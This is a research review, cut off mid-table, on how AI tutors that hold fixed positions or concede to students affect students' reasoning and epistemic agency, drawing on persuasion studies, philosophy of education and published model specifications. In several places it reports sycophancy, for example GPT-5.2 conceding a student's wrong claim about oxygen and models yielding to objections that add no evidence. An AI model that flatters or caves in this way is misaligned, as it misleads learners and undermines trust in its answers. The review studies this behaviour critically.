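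A tutor can also be kind without conceding the point. When the student who already felt dumb asked for reassurance about oxygen, GPT-5.2 apologised and said the student was right "in a general sense". Claude also apologised and said the confusion was very common, but then explained that breathing is how oxygen gets to the cells. This fits Monteil and Chambres's finding that people do better after a disagreement if their partner affirms their competence.

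*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a tutor that used questions to help students correct their mistakes. The tutor led them to the right answer after 64% of their errors. On a test of the material they had practised, these students scored 9 percentage points higher than students who got only explanations (p = 0.048). The benefit didn't extend to a topic they hadn't practised. It also didn't clearly depend on how much students knew beforehand, so correction may help weaker students too. However, the experiment didn't include a tutor that agreed with mistakes.

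Agreement might still stop some discouraged students from quitting. To find out, researchers would have to compare a tutor that gives in with one that corrects students kindly, and record how long struggling students keep practising and how well they do alone afterwards. Even if the agreeable tutor kept more of them practising, it would eventually have to correct their mistakes, and they might then wonder which of its earlier assurances were true.

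## Does a model that argues a fixed case teach reasoning or only change conclusions?

Researchers who study persuasion often instruct a model to argue one side of a question. Outside mathematics practice, their experiments are the closest thing to a test of a fixed-position tutor. Chatbots can still drift toward a user's opinion during a debate, but when they keep to their assigned side, people often change their conclusions. Few of these experiments have measured whether people also get better at reaching conclusions on their own.

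### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why talking to an AI model weakens people's belief in conspiracy theories. They first showed this effect in 2024. It was unusually large and lasted at least two months.

In two new experiments, 2,193 US adults each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model summarized each answer in one statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, and the person rated the statement again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

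| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, the one without evidence, was clearly less effective than the standard one, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. In that version the AI still told people that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. If people had simply been deferring to an AI, this version should have worked nearly as well as the rest,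 so they seem to have responded to the reasons the AI gave.

The second experiment tested whether the AI needed a conversation to change people's beliefs. Some participants got a single message that answered the reasons they had given. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the effect, so a good argument that addresses a person's own reasons can produce most of the change. Since nobody can argue with a single message or change its author's mind, changing someone's conclusion doesn't require a partner who can be persuaded.

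The conversations changed beliefs but may not have made people more open to evidence. About 12 days after one of the 2024 experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire that rated their own actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to revise beliefs in response to evidence. People with higher scores had changed their beliefs more, but those who had argued with the AI about their conspiracy theory scored almost the same as those who had chatted about something else (*d* = 0.04).

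### What if the case is false?

In the conspiracy experiments, the AI usually had the better case, but in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), AI advisers argued for assigned answers that were sometimes false. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Some advisers were always right in the first four conversations, and others were always wrong.

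Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whom to trust. Advisers with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record gave advisers no advantage. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were very confident in their own answer.

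This makes the conspiracy results less reassuring. People respond to what looks like evidence, but they may not be able to tell whether the evidence is good. A student who accepts 1/3 in the two-children problem after hearing a fluent case for it might have accepted a fluent case for 1/2 just as readily. If a tutor's answer key contains a mistake, the student probably won't discover it by listening to the tutor defend the key.

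### Myths about the brain

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, applied the conspiracy method to a task closer to teaching. They asked 375 adults to rate how strongly they believed 16 common misconceptions about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. They then randomly assigned people to three groups. One group had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the misconception each person believed most strongly. Another read a textbook-style passage on the same subject, and the third chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. The table shows average belief in each person's strongest misconception, out of 100, for people who completed every survey.

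| Activity | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the misconception | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Corbett and Tangen conclude that the AI's advantage over the textbook had faded by two months because the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the gap in the table is about as large at two months as it was straight after the activity. The data fit a lasting advantage of eight or nine points about as well as one that disappeared. The more obvious change is in the third group, whose belief fell by 14 points although nobody had corrected it. This probably happened because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time.

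The comparison may also overstate the AI's advantage, because the passages explained the science but addressed the misconception only indirectly. In the physics experiment described earlier, a video that named and refuted misconceptions did almost as well as one with a dialogue, so a more direct passage might have narrowed the gap.

Belief in the other 15 misconceptions hardly changed, and the three groups didn't differ. If arguing with the AI had taught people to ask what supports a popular claim, they might have become more doubtful about these as well. This is a weak test, because learning how much of the brain we use gives no reason to doubt that body language exposes liars. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, people did become more sceptical of other conspiracy theories. Corbett and Tangen suggest that conspiracy beliefs support one another, while misconceptions about psychology are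 mostly isolated.

### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested the skill itself by asking people to judge new cases alone. In three 40-minute sessions, held two weeks apart, 67 adults in the US and UK judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated.

Each session had three parts:

1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
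2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. The chatbot could search the web. If the participant was wrong, it argued for the correct answer, and if the participant was right, it backed them up.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The researchers had first removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so it was about as reliable as a tutor with an answer key. It was also persuasive. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher after the discussion.

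On the new items, however, participants did worse each time, and their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy on the items they judged at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this drop was not statistically significant.

Some participants thought they were learning. Rani and colleagues describe 18 of the 67 as sceptical at first but gradually coming to trust the AI, and one of these said it had taught them to check several credible sources. But another participant wrote that the AI had done the checking for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

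### Did the chatbot make people worse?

The study doesn't show that AI caused the fall of 15.3 points, because it had no group that judged the same items over the same month without AI. Such a group might have got worse too.

The items could explain the fall. There were only 49 across the study, and Rani and colleagues don't describe matching them for difficulty from week to week. Their analysis allows for differences between participants but not between items. Almost all the decline was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. Participants who had started to guess would probably have done worse on both. If they had just become more inclined to call everything real, they should have done better on the real ones. A few especially convincing fakes in the last session would produce this pattern.

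Rani and colleagues raise the possibility that fatigue could also explain the decline. The new items always came at the end of a session, after several long conversations, including in the first week. Fatigue can therefore explain the decline only if people tired more quickly, or cared less, by the third session. The smaller decline at the start of sessions fits this explanation, but it also fits a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot that wears off between sessions.

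The study better supports the more modest conclusion that a month of being corrected taught people little about spotting fakes. Participants' judgments were no better at the start of the last session than at the start of the first. Even this conclusion assumes that the items in the two sessions were about equally hard.

### Which conversations went with learning?

Rani and colleagues also had a model classify the conversations by 21 features, such as whether the chatbot asked guiding questions or told people to check sources. They then looked at how each feature correlated with accuracy on fake items.

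Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18) but higher accuracy on new items afterwards (r = 0.29). When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse afterwards (r = −0.42). When it played devil's advocate, they tended to be much less accurate during the conversation (r = −0.56) and somewhat less accurate afterwards (r = −0.24). The devil's advocate result seems to conflict with the Geneva experiments, in which children learned from an adult who always disagreed, but it is based on only six cases.

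The result for guiding questions is what a teacher might hope for, and it resembles the contrast between practice and exam scores in the mathematics trials. But the evidence is weak. With 21 features and three measures of accuracy, a few correlations of this size would appear by chance. The chatbot also argued only with people who had answered wrongly, so those who were already bad at spotting fakes probably got more fact-checking and fewer open questions. To separate the effect of the chatbot's approach from that of people's existing skill, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that argues.

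By a count of key phrases, the chatbot's probing fell from 36% in the first session to about 26% in the last, while participants' expressions of agreement rose from 21% to 28.5%. Participants who got worse over the month may have done so partly because the chatbot questioned them less.

### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tested a chatbot that mostly asked questions. They randomly assigned 400 US adults to a 12-minute conversation about intellectual humility or one of the same length about pets, healthcare or firefighters. In the humility conversation, participants explained the idea in their own words, applied it to situations, and then came up with their own examples. Each time, the chatbot replied briefly and asked one open question.

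Participants rated their own humility on a seven-point scale before the conversation, right after it, and two weeks later. The humility group's average rose by 0.26 points and the other group's by 0.07, a difference of about 0.19 points (effect size 0.46). Two weeks later the difference was the same.

Higher ratings may not mean that participants reason better. The chatbot was instructed to teach three things, including willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. Participants rated six statements, including "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." Someone who has just spent 12 minutes explaining why this is good may agree more strongly whether or not they do it. The two-week follow-up makes a passing mood an unlikely explanation, but people may still remember the approved answer.

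Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by arguing that behaviour is hard to interpret, since someone who stays polite in a disagreement may just dislike conflict. But researchers could at least add a task like Porter and Valant's, in which students choose which evidence to read and can revise their answer. Without such a task, it would be a mistake to conclude that questions make people open-minded and arguments don't. The conspiracy conversations, which weren't about open-mindedness, had no effect on how open-minded people rated themselves.

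### Questions about a student's essay

Socratic writing assistants ask about the weaknesses in a student's argument without supplying a better one. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues built one called MAIKE for secondary-school students (*Thinking Is Not Writing*, 2026). It picks a weak point in an essay, asks the student about it, and then helps the student plan a revision, but doesn't write any of the text. If a student claims that getting the right answer shows they have learned something, MAIKE might ask how.

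The researchers tried MAIKE in four Swiss classes. Students wrote an essay on whether AI changes what it means to learn, then spent about an hour revising it with a chatbot. Half used MAIKE, and half used a simpler educational chatbot that ran on the same language model and was also instructed not to supply answers. Teachers marked the essays without knowing which chatbot each student had used.

| | MAIKE (30 students) | Simpler chatbot (32 students) |
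|---|---|---|
| Essay score improved | 40% | 41% |
| Essay score got worse | 0% | 9% |
| Share of students' messages that discussed ideas | 56% | 44% |

MAIKE seems to have prompted more discussion of ideas, though the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. It had no visible effect on how many students improved. Among MAIKE's users, those who more often followed a discussion of an idea with a real change to the essay tended to gain more (ρ = 0.49), but this wasn't true in the other group. Perhaps a good question helps only if the student uses it to revise, but more able students may also be better at turning a discussion into a revision.

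Favero and colleagues describe more encouraging results from other researchers. Wang studied students writing in a second language and found that those who used an assistant that only asked questions improved their use of evidence and counterarguments more than those who got feedback from peers and teachers. Namaziandost and Teng found larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic chatbot than with an ordinary chatbot or no chatbot. Danry and colleagues found that people spotted flawed logic more accurately when an AI phrased its feedback as a question than when it explained the flaw.

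Danry's result is the most direct comparison of asking with telling, but it concerns judgments people made with the AI's help. In the MAIKE study, both chatbots held back their answers, and nobody wrote a second essay alone.

### Debating with an AI

Debate gives the student a position to attack. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 US adults argue with GPT-5.1 about political issues such as postal voting, while another 58 wrote essays without AI. They randomly assigned people to argue for their own view or against it. The AI took the other side, and conversations typically lasted about 16 minutes. Two weeks later, 350 of the 527 participants returned to discuss a new issue.

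In one of the few experiments to randomly vary how combative an AI partner is, the AI persistently tried to win against some participants. With others it looked for common ground, though it didn't have to compromise. For people defending their own view, this made no significant difference. In both versions, they moved towards the AI's position and thought better of people who held it. For people arguing against their own view, the cooperative version reduced the gap between how they rated their own side and the other side by 0.26 standard deviations more than the combative one did.

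Immediately afterwards, people who had to argue against their own view while an AI defended it were worse at seeing the other side's perspective than those who had to argue against their own view in an essay (*d* = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an articulate AI support what participants really thought discouraged them from reconsidering. These participants' general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose slightly over the next two weeks, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

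In some of the experiment's debates, the AI offered participants £1 for changing its mind, which bears indirectly on the question of whether an AI can be persuaded. Participants offered the bonus reported more critical reflection than other debaters (*d* = 0.70). People may think harder when they believe they can win the argument, or when they are offered money. The AI was still trying to win, and participants rated their own critical reflection.

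The experiment did not measure skill in reasoning, and neither did the evaluation of *PolyDebate*, a system for practising debate with an AI opponent. *PolyDebate* (2026) reports that the opponent's replies scored 4.0 overall, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary language model, and showed debating techniques more visibly. The evaluation also covered the quality of the feedback and users' opinions of the system, but not whether users argued better on their own afterwards.

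### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people either to an AI that can change its position in response to a good argument or to one that never does, then measure how well those people reason without the AI. Searches of recent preprints found no such experiment, though they could have missed one published only in a journal.

Several studies vary the AI's stance but measure only opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared objective and sycophantic versions of an AI and found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, although they rated the objective version lower for respect. People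 can change their opinions for good or bad reasons, so neither result shows which group reasoned better.

*Search or Chat?* (2026) did measure reasoning. People learned about a debated topic with either a chatbot or a search engine, and the level of critical reasoning in their written justifications was almost identical (2.82 and 2.85). But the study did not compare different ways of responding to an argument.

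*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) varied whether an AI changed its mind. One AI agent made a persuasive case, and a second agent either came to agree or kept disagreeing. People found the case more persuasive when the second agent came to agree. This could be a problem for tutors that respond to evidence too, because a student who sees the tutor concede may take the concession itself as proof.

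## Does a fixed or a sycophantic tutor weaken students' epistemic agency?

A student can take a tutor's concession as proof that they are right, or its refusal to concede as proof that they are wrong. Either way, they may reach a true belief without having judged the reasons for it. Over time this could weaken their epistemic agency, but that depends partly on what epistemic agency includes, and philosophers and education researchers give different accounts of it.

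### Control, reasons and responsibility

*AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) treats epistemic agency as control over how one forms and revises beliefs. The main example is Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science doesn't support this. She is free to change her mind, but AI can make that harder than keeping her old belief. Propagandists can target her, her feeds may show her only people who agree with her, and she may see statistics linking skin colour to success without an explanation of the causes. On this account, epistemic agency depends on a person's surroundings as well as their abilities.

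In *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), the philosopher Catherine Elgin also regards people as agents rather than observers, and she puts more weight on the community. Larson explains in *Responsibility to Reflect* that Elgin thinks people should reason only from beliefs and principles they could defend among epistemic equals. They have to find out how others see their beliefs, but a majority vote doesn't settle the matter, because members of the community owe one another reasons.

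Larson compares two people who hold the same religious belief. One grew up with it and can't say why it is true. The other encountered it as an adult, worked through the confusing parts and can explain it. Elgin calls the first person's belief heteronomous and the second's autonomous. Two students who both answer 1/3 to the two-children problem can differ in the same way.

Scardamalia (2000), in *Can Schools Enter a Knowledge Society?*, describes epistemic agency as the work a student does in noticing how their own idea relates to something outside it, such as a classmate's claim or an established theory, and working through the relation until they reach some resolution, ideally a better idea. The hard part for teachers is leaving this work to the student. Scardamalia and Bereiter (2008), in *Pedagogical Biases in Educational Technologies*, argue that software should also leave this work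 to students, by giving them the means to take responsibility for what they contribute to the class's knowledge.

Stroupe (2014), in *Examining Classroom Science Practice Communities*, uses a more demanding definition of epistemic agents as people who take, or are given, responsibility for shaping a community's knowledge and practice. Stroupe followed five new science teachers and found that teachers and students signalled whether an idea was to be worked on or only marked right or wrong. These signals influenced how many students shared ideas with the class and how many ideas the class kept discussing.

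In *Addressing the Epistemic Elephant in the Room*, Miller, Manz and colleagues (2018) see a contradiction in American science standards. The standards ask students to do science, but in practice students mostly imitate methods and learn content that other people have chosen. Miller and colleagues find this problem even in a lesson that most reformers would admire, in which seventh-graders investigate which of two lakes is more at risk from an invasive water flea.

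These accounts cover three things that a tutor could affect separately:

- *Ability*: The student can tell a good reason from a bad one.
- *Opportunity*: The student gets to use that ability before someone else does the judging.
- *Standing*: Other people treat the student as someone whose reasons count.

Elzinga (2020), in *A relational account of intellectual autonomy*, argues that people can't be intellectually autonomous without a sense of their standing as equal members of the epistemic community. Students don't necessarily have to earn that standing by being right. *Safeguarding the Epistemic Agency of Intellectually Disabled Learners* proposes that teachers presume their students' epistemic agency as an ethical principle, because otherwise they may exclude some students altogether.

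### Deferring to a tutor that never gives way

One argument against fixed-position tutors concerns ability and opportunity:

1. Students tend to defer to a knowledgeable partner who never gives way.
2. A student who defers accepts an answer without assessing the reasons for it.
3. Students who rarely assess reasons become less able or less willing to do so.
4. Therefore, a fixed-position tutor weakens students' epistemic agency.

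Like a fixed tutor, a textbook never changes its answer when a student objects, but students can still check it. They can work through an example, compare two books, or find a misprint. If a fixed answer were enough to make people defer, textbooks would make them defer too.

Unlike a textbook, however, a fixed-position tutor replies to every objection, including the good ones, and a student who runs out of things to say may give in. A student who spots the gap in a textbook's case for 1/3 keeps the objection, because the book offers no reply to it.

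The first premise also depends on how the tutor behaves. In the studies of moral reasoning, children rarely challenged their mothers, but the Geneva adult, who never conceded a point, kept children thinking by not letting them settle the matter by agreeing. What students are allowed to do in class may matter as much as whether the teacher gives way. According to Stroupe et al. (2018), when teachers treat students as technicians, the students learn that the teacher is the only epistemic authority in the room.

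Deference is not always a failure. Carter and Levy argue in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* that any autonomy worth having depends on other people and on tools. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) hold that autonomy comes in degrees and includes both trusting others with good reason and figuring things out for oneself. Some philosophers go further, arguing that a person with access to a more reliable opinion has no epistemic reason to work out their own.

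That view makes more sense for a patient choosing a treatment than for a student doing an exercise, because the exercise is for practice and nobody needs the answer. Students also need good reasons for their trust. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers trusted reliable advisers no more than unreliable ones. A student who can sometimes check the tutor's answers can better judge when to defer.

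### Reasoning with a partner who can't be moved

Another argument is mainly about standing:

1. Two people reason together about a question only if each would change their answer for a good enough reason.
2. A fixed-position tutor wouldn't change its answer for any reason.
3. Therefore, a student can't reason together with such a tutor about the question.
4. Epistemic agency requires partners with whom one can reason in this way.
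5. Therefore, a fixed-position tutor fails to give students something that epistemic agency requires.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler defended a similar idea about human teachers in *The Language of Education* (1960). He held that teaching partly means submitting one's reasons to the student's own judgment.

On settled questions, though, a teacher may owe students only an explanation. A teacher who can prove that the square root of 2 is irrational won't change their mind, and it would be silly to pretend otherwise. The student can still question every step. As Scardamalia points out, other people still need to understand an answer even when an authority can supply it.

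The teacher with the proof would still give it up if a student found a real gap. Because the proof has no gap, the teacher behaves just like a tutor that would ignore one. They would act differently only when the stored answer is wrong or incomplete, so the argument matters little in practice for 3x + 5 = 20 and much more for subjects like history.

Someone could still object to the fixed-position tutor on settled questions, because it would have ignored the student even if the student had been right. This is a moral objection to how the tutor treats the student. An experiment could show whether this treatment affects learning or motivation, but not whether it wrongs a student whose learning and motivation are unaffected.

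### Is a fixed answer indoctrination?

Philosophers of education have long argued about when a confident teacher becomes an indoctrinator. In *Educating Reason* (1988), Harvey Siegel judges this by how the student holds a belief. In his view, indoctrinated students can't or won't evaluate the belief, and they hold it whatever the evidence. Young children have to accept some things before they can understand the reasons for them, but Siegel doesn't count this as indoctrination if teachers later give the reasons and encourage children to assess them.

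By this standard, a fixed-position tutor need not indoctrinate students. If it explains why three kinds of family remain and invites the student to check the count, the student may conclude from the count that the answer is 1/3, and may later revise that belief even though the tutor never will.

If a sycophantic tutor always confirms a student's opinion, regardless of the evidence, the student may end up holding that opinion in the way that worries Siegel, even though the tutor, unlike an indoctrinator, imposes nothing. No study has shown that this happens.

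Michael Hand distinguishes directive teaching, in which the teacher aims to persuade students of a particular view, from nondirective teaching, in which the teacher presents several views without favouring one. He thinks teachers should be directive if the evidence and arguments clearly favour one view, even if some people disagree with it, and nondirective if people can reasonably hold different views.

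The answer to the two-children problem depends on how the family was found. A tutor can be directive about the answer in each case, but it shouldn't teach 1/3 without qualification. The effect of a moderate minimum wage on employment is a better candidate for nondirective teaching, because economists disagree about the evidence.

Hand's test is more useful for deciding what to put in an answer key than for deciding how a tutor should respond when a student finds a mistake in one. Scheffler's idea of submitting one's reasons to the student is a better guide for the second decision.

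### Firm on method, reticent about conclusions

Philosophy for children, which Matthew Lipman and Ann Margaret Sharp developed in the United States from the 1970s, is another model for teachers. The children read a story together, raise questions about it and discuss them as a "community of inquiry". Laurance Splitter and Sharp describe the method in *Teaching for Better Thinking* (1995). The teacher is firm about how the discussion goes, asking for reasons, examples and counterexamples and pointing out when two claims conflict. But the teacher mostly keeps quiet about their own conclusions, so that children don't simply adopt them.

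This gives children both opportunity and standing, since the discussion follows their reasons. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes an AI "knowledge-building partner" that supports inquiry without claiming epistemic authority.

The method may not suit a student working alone with a tutor. In a classroom, the other children offer positions to criticise, but a student alone with a reticent tutor has only their own. And on a question with a known answer, a tutor that hides its view while steering the student towards it isn't really reticent. The student is likely to start guessing which answer the tutor will accept, which Scardamalia considers the usual pattern in classrooms where the teacher already knows the answer. Hand also objects that teachers shouldn't stay neutral about moral standards that have a sound justification.

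A tutor can also take over a student's thinking without arguing for any conclusion. *From Explanatory Closure to Constrained Narrative* analyses four conversations with ChatGPT in which Guo, Duan and Wang wrote the student's lines. In one, the student hesitantly asks who has the right to explain cultural belongings in a museum, then asks for a more academic version. ChatGPT turns the hesitation into a polished argument about institutions and the visitor's position, and the student then wonders which ideas are still theirs. Because the student is invented, the example can't show how often this happens to real students, but a rule against the tutor stating conclusions wouldn't prevent it.

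### Losing the resistance

The case against sycophantic tutors starts from the value of disagreement:

1. Students find out whether a belief is well founded partly by seeing whether it survives objections.
2. A sycophantic tutor raises few objections and drops them when the student insists.
3. Therefore, a student who relies on such a tutor loses a way of testing beliefs.

Elgin considers responsible disagreement an asset because it can expose weaknesses in the views people currently accept. A tutor that agrees with everything can't expose these weaknesses, and its agreement is no evidence that the student is right.

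The student can still test the belief elsewhere, by asking a classmate, taking an exam, or trying the idea out. In the debugging study, a program would still perform badly however much the chatbot praised the student's theory. So the conclusion is true but limited, and how much it matters depends on what other tests the student meets.

Students who feel sure they are right have little reason to look for such tests. Half the participants in the debugging study noticed no difference between the sycophantic chatbot and the franker one. Coeckelbergh's point about effort applies here, because checking elsewhere takes extra time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made human interaction feel more effortful, though their participants were discussing personal matters. Regular exams and class discussions would protect students better than advice to check for themselves, since these also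 test beliefs that students never thought to question.

### One tutor for millions of students

A final argument concerns students as a group:

1. Students who use the same tutor hear similar answers and similar ways of framing a question.
2. They therefore have fewer different ideas to compare, and less reason to disagree.
3. Without disagreement, they have fewer occasions to test what they believe.
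4. Therefore, a very widely used tutor weakens their epistemic agency.

Suppose one teacher in five teaches 1/3 without qualification, and five friends have different teachers who make this mistake independently. The chance that all five friends learn the incomplete answer is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. If the friends instead share a tutor that has a one-in-five chance of always making the mistake, the chance is 1 in 5. The expected number of misled students is the same either way, but if the shared tutor makes the mistake, none of the friends can point it out to the others.

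Real teachers are less independent than this because they often use the same textbooks and have similar training. A textbook adopted nationwide raises the same concern. *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that control over the flow of evidence affects what people believe and what they can justify, so whoever controls such a source has considerable power.

The evidence that AI narrows people's thinking comes mostly from outside education. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could get story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated as more creative but that were also more alike. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one side influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. Both studies tested adults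 in single sessions, so they show that the effect is possible but not that it builds up over years of tutoring.

Students' views can also become more alike because they are learning. If the solution to an equation is x = 5, everyone in the class should end up agreeing on it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to a chatbot made people's views more similar and more accurate, but a more sycophantic chatbot made them converge less. A sycophantic tutor might therefore preserve a variety of opinions, but students would keep theirs without having to defend them.

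Even a tutor that responds to evidence may give students little agency by Stroupe's standard, because a tutor without memory can't pass one student's correction on to anyone else. To let students shape what others learn, developers would have to collect good objections and use them to correct the tutor.

### Does it matter if the tutor has no beliefs?

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* argues that what a model writes doesn't count as knowledge, because models lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. The claim about resistance is too strong as a description of behaviour, since some models do resist revising their earlier answers. But if models have no normative commitments, even a tutor that revises its answers in response to evidence only behaves as though a student has persuaded it.

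Coeckelbergh leaves aside whether AI can be an epistemic agent and looks only at how it affects people. The arguments about deference, lost resistance and narrowing don't require an answer to that question either, because they depend on what students hear and how they respond. Experiments could test whether students challenge a fixed-position tutor less over time, whether those with a sycophantic tutor check fewer of their beliefs elsewhere, and whether classes that share a tutor give less varied answers.

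The argument about reasoning together is harder to separate from what kind of thing the tutor is. If reasoning together requires a partner with beliefs, the argument counts against every language model tutor and gives no reason to prefer one that responds to evidence. Requiring something less than belief might avoid this problem. Elgin distinguishes belief from acceptance, but according to New Books Network, acceptance involves reflection and assessment, so a model that can't reflect can't accept anything either.

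A more modest version of the argument would require only that the student's good reasons can change the tutor's answer. The student can then practise finding an objection, stating it clearly and seeing what follows from it, whether or not the tutor believes anything. This supports ability and opportunity, but it may not provide standing, which seems to require someone who can recognise the student as an equal. Researchers could measure whether students feel respected, but not whether that feeling is justified, since a student might feel respected even if the tutor respects nobody.

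In *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, Standley (2025) argues that teachers have a special obligation to look after their own habits of forming beliefs. If a model can't have obligations, the tutor's developers and the schools that choose it would have to take on some of this responsibility, for example by checking which of its firm answers should be firm.

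## What should a tutor's behaviour specification say about changing its mind?

A behaviour specification is a written statement of how a model should act, which developers use to train, prompt or test it. AI companies publish general specifications, and a school or tutoring company can add its own instructions. The AI companies already forbid their models to agree with people just to please them. A tutor also needs guidance on when to concede a point, and the companies give much less of that.

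### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", which rules out vague answers meant to placate people and even white lies. Claude should be only as confident as the evidence and sound reasoning allow. It should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and good arguments.

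OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to give the same facts however a user phrases the question. If the user states an opinion, the model can sympathise with it but shouldn't change its own stance "solely to agree with the user".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
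|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No empty validation or white lies | No change of stance just to agree, and no white lies |
| Revising an answer | Match confidence to evidence and reasoning | Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does |
| Independent thinking | Encourage it, and avoid reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection | Assume that users want to learn, and don't set out to persuade them unless they ask |
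| Contested questions | Present several perspectives, and keep opinions on divisive political topics private | Present the main views, usually without taking a stance on moral questions |

OpenAI's rule on sycophancy covers when a model should keep its stance, but no matching rule covers when it should change it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user doubts that the Earth is round because the horizon looks flat. In the recommended reply, the assistant explains why the curve is hard to see from the ground and points out that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. This is a good reply to a bad argument, but a tutor's developer would want to add an example in which the user's argument is good.

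Askell and Carlsmith recognise that learners need different treatment from other users. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if a person has said they want to improve their own abilities, Claude shouldn't encourage them to depend on Claude.

Developers can also restrict how much help a model gives. In an example from an early version of the Model Spec, a developer tells a mathematics tutor to give a ninth-grader hints but not the solution. OpenAI says that the developer's instructions take precedence if they conflict with the student's. A tutor's specification should therefore let an argument about probability change the tutor's answer, but not let an argument for being told the solution change its teaching method.

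### Guidance written for education

Google designed LearnLM, its family of models for education, around five principles: encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity, and help learners think about their own thinking. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues note that Google's rubric also warns tutors against giving answers too quickly or withholding them unproductively. They find this too vague because it doesn't specify when a tutor should give an answer and when it should withhold one. ChatGPT's study mode also mainly concerns how to teach. A tutor could teach in any of these ways and still never revise an answer.

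The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges in England. In January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. According to the law firm Stone King's summary, *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* (2026), the section on cognitive development responds to the risk of "cognitive offload", in which students leave their thinking to the software. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards.

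Preventing offloading is a sensible aim, given how much unrestricted help hurt exam scores in the Turkish trial. But a tutor could make students do all the work and still ignore every good objection they raise.

### Eight rules

The evidence supports some rules for tutors much better than others.

| Rule for the tutor | Strength of the evidence | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the student for an answer and a reason before giving yours. | Moderate, but indirect | Have a random half of students commit first, then compare unassisted scores |
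| 2. Work through the student's reason before judging it. | Good for models' accuracy, none for students' learning | Give the tutor good and bad arguments that sound equally convincing |
| 3. If the reason bears on the question, revise your answer and name what changed. | Weak | Ask students a week later why the answer changed |
| 4. If the student offers nothing new, check your work. If it holds up, keep your answer and ask for a reason. | Strong that models yield too easily, mixed on whether instructions help | Object in several different wordings without adding evidence |
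| 5. Distinguish settled questions, contested questions and questions of value. | Mostly philosophical argument | Reverse the student's stated opinion and see whether the tutor reclassifies the question |
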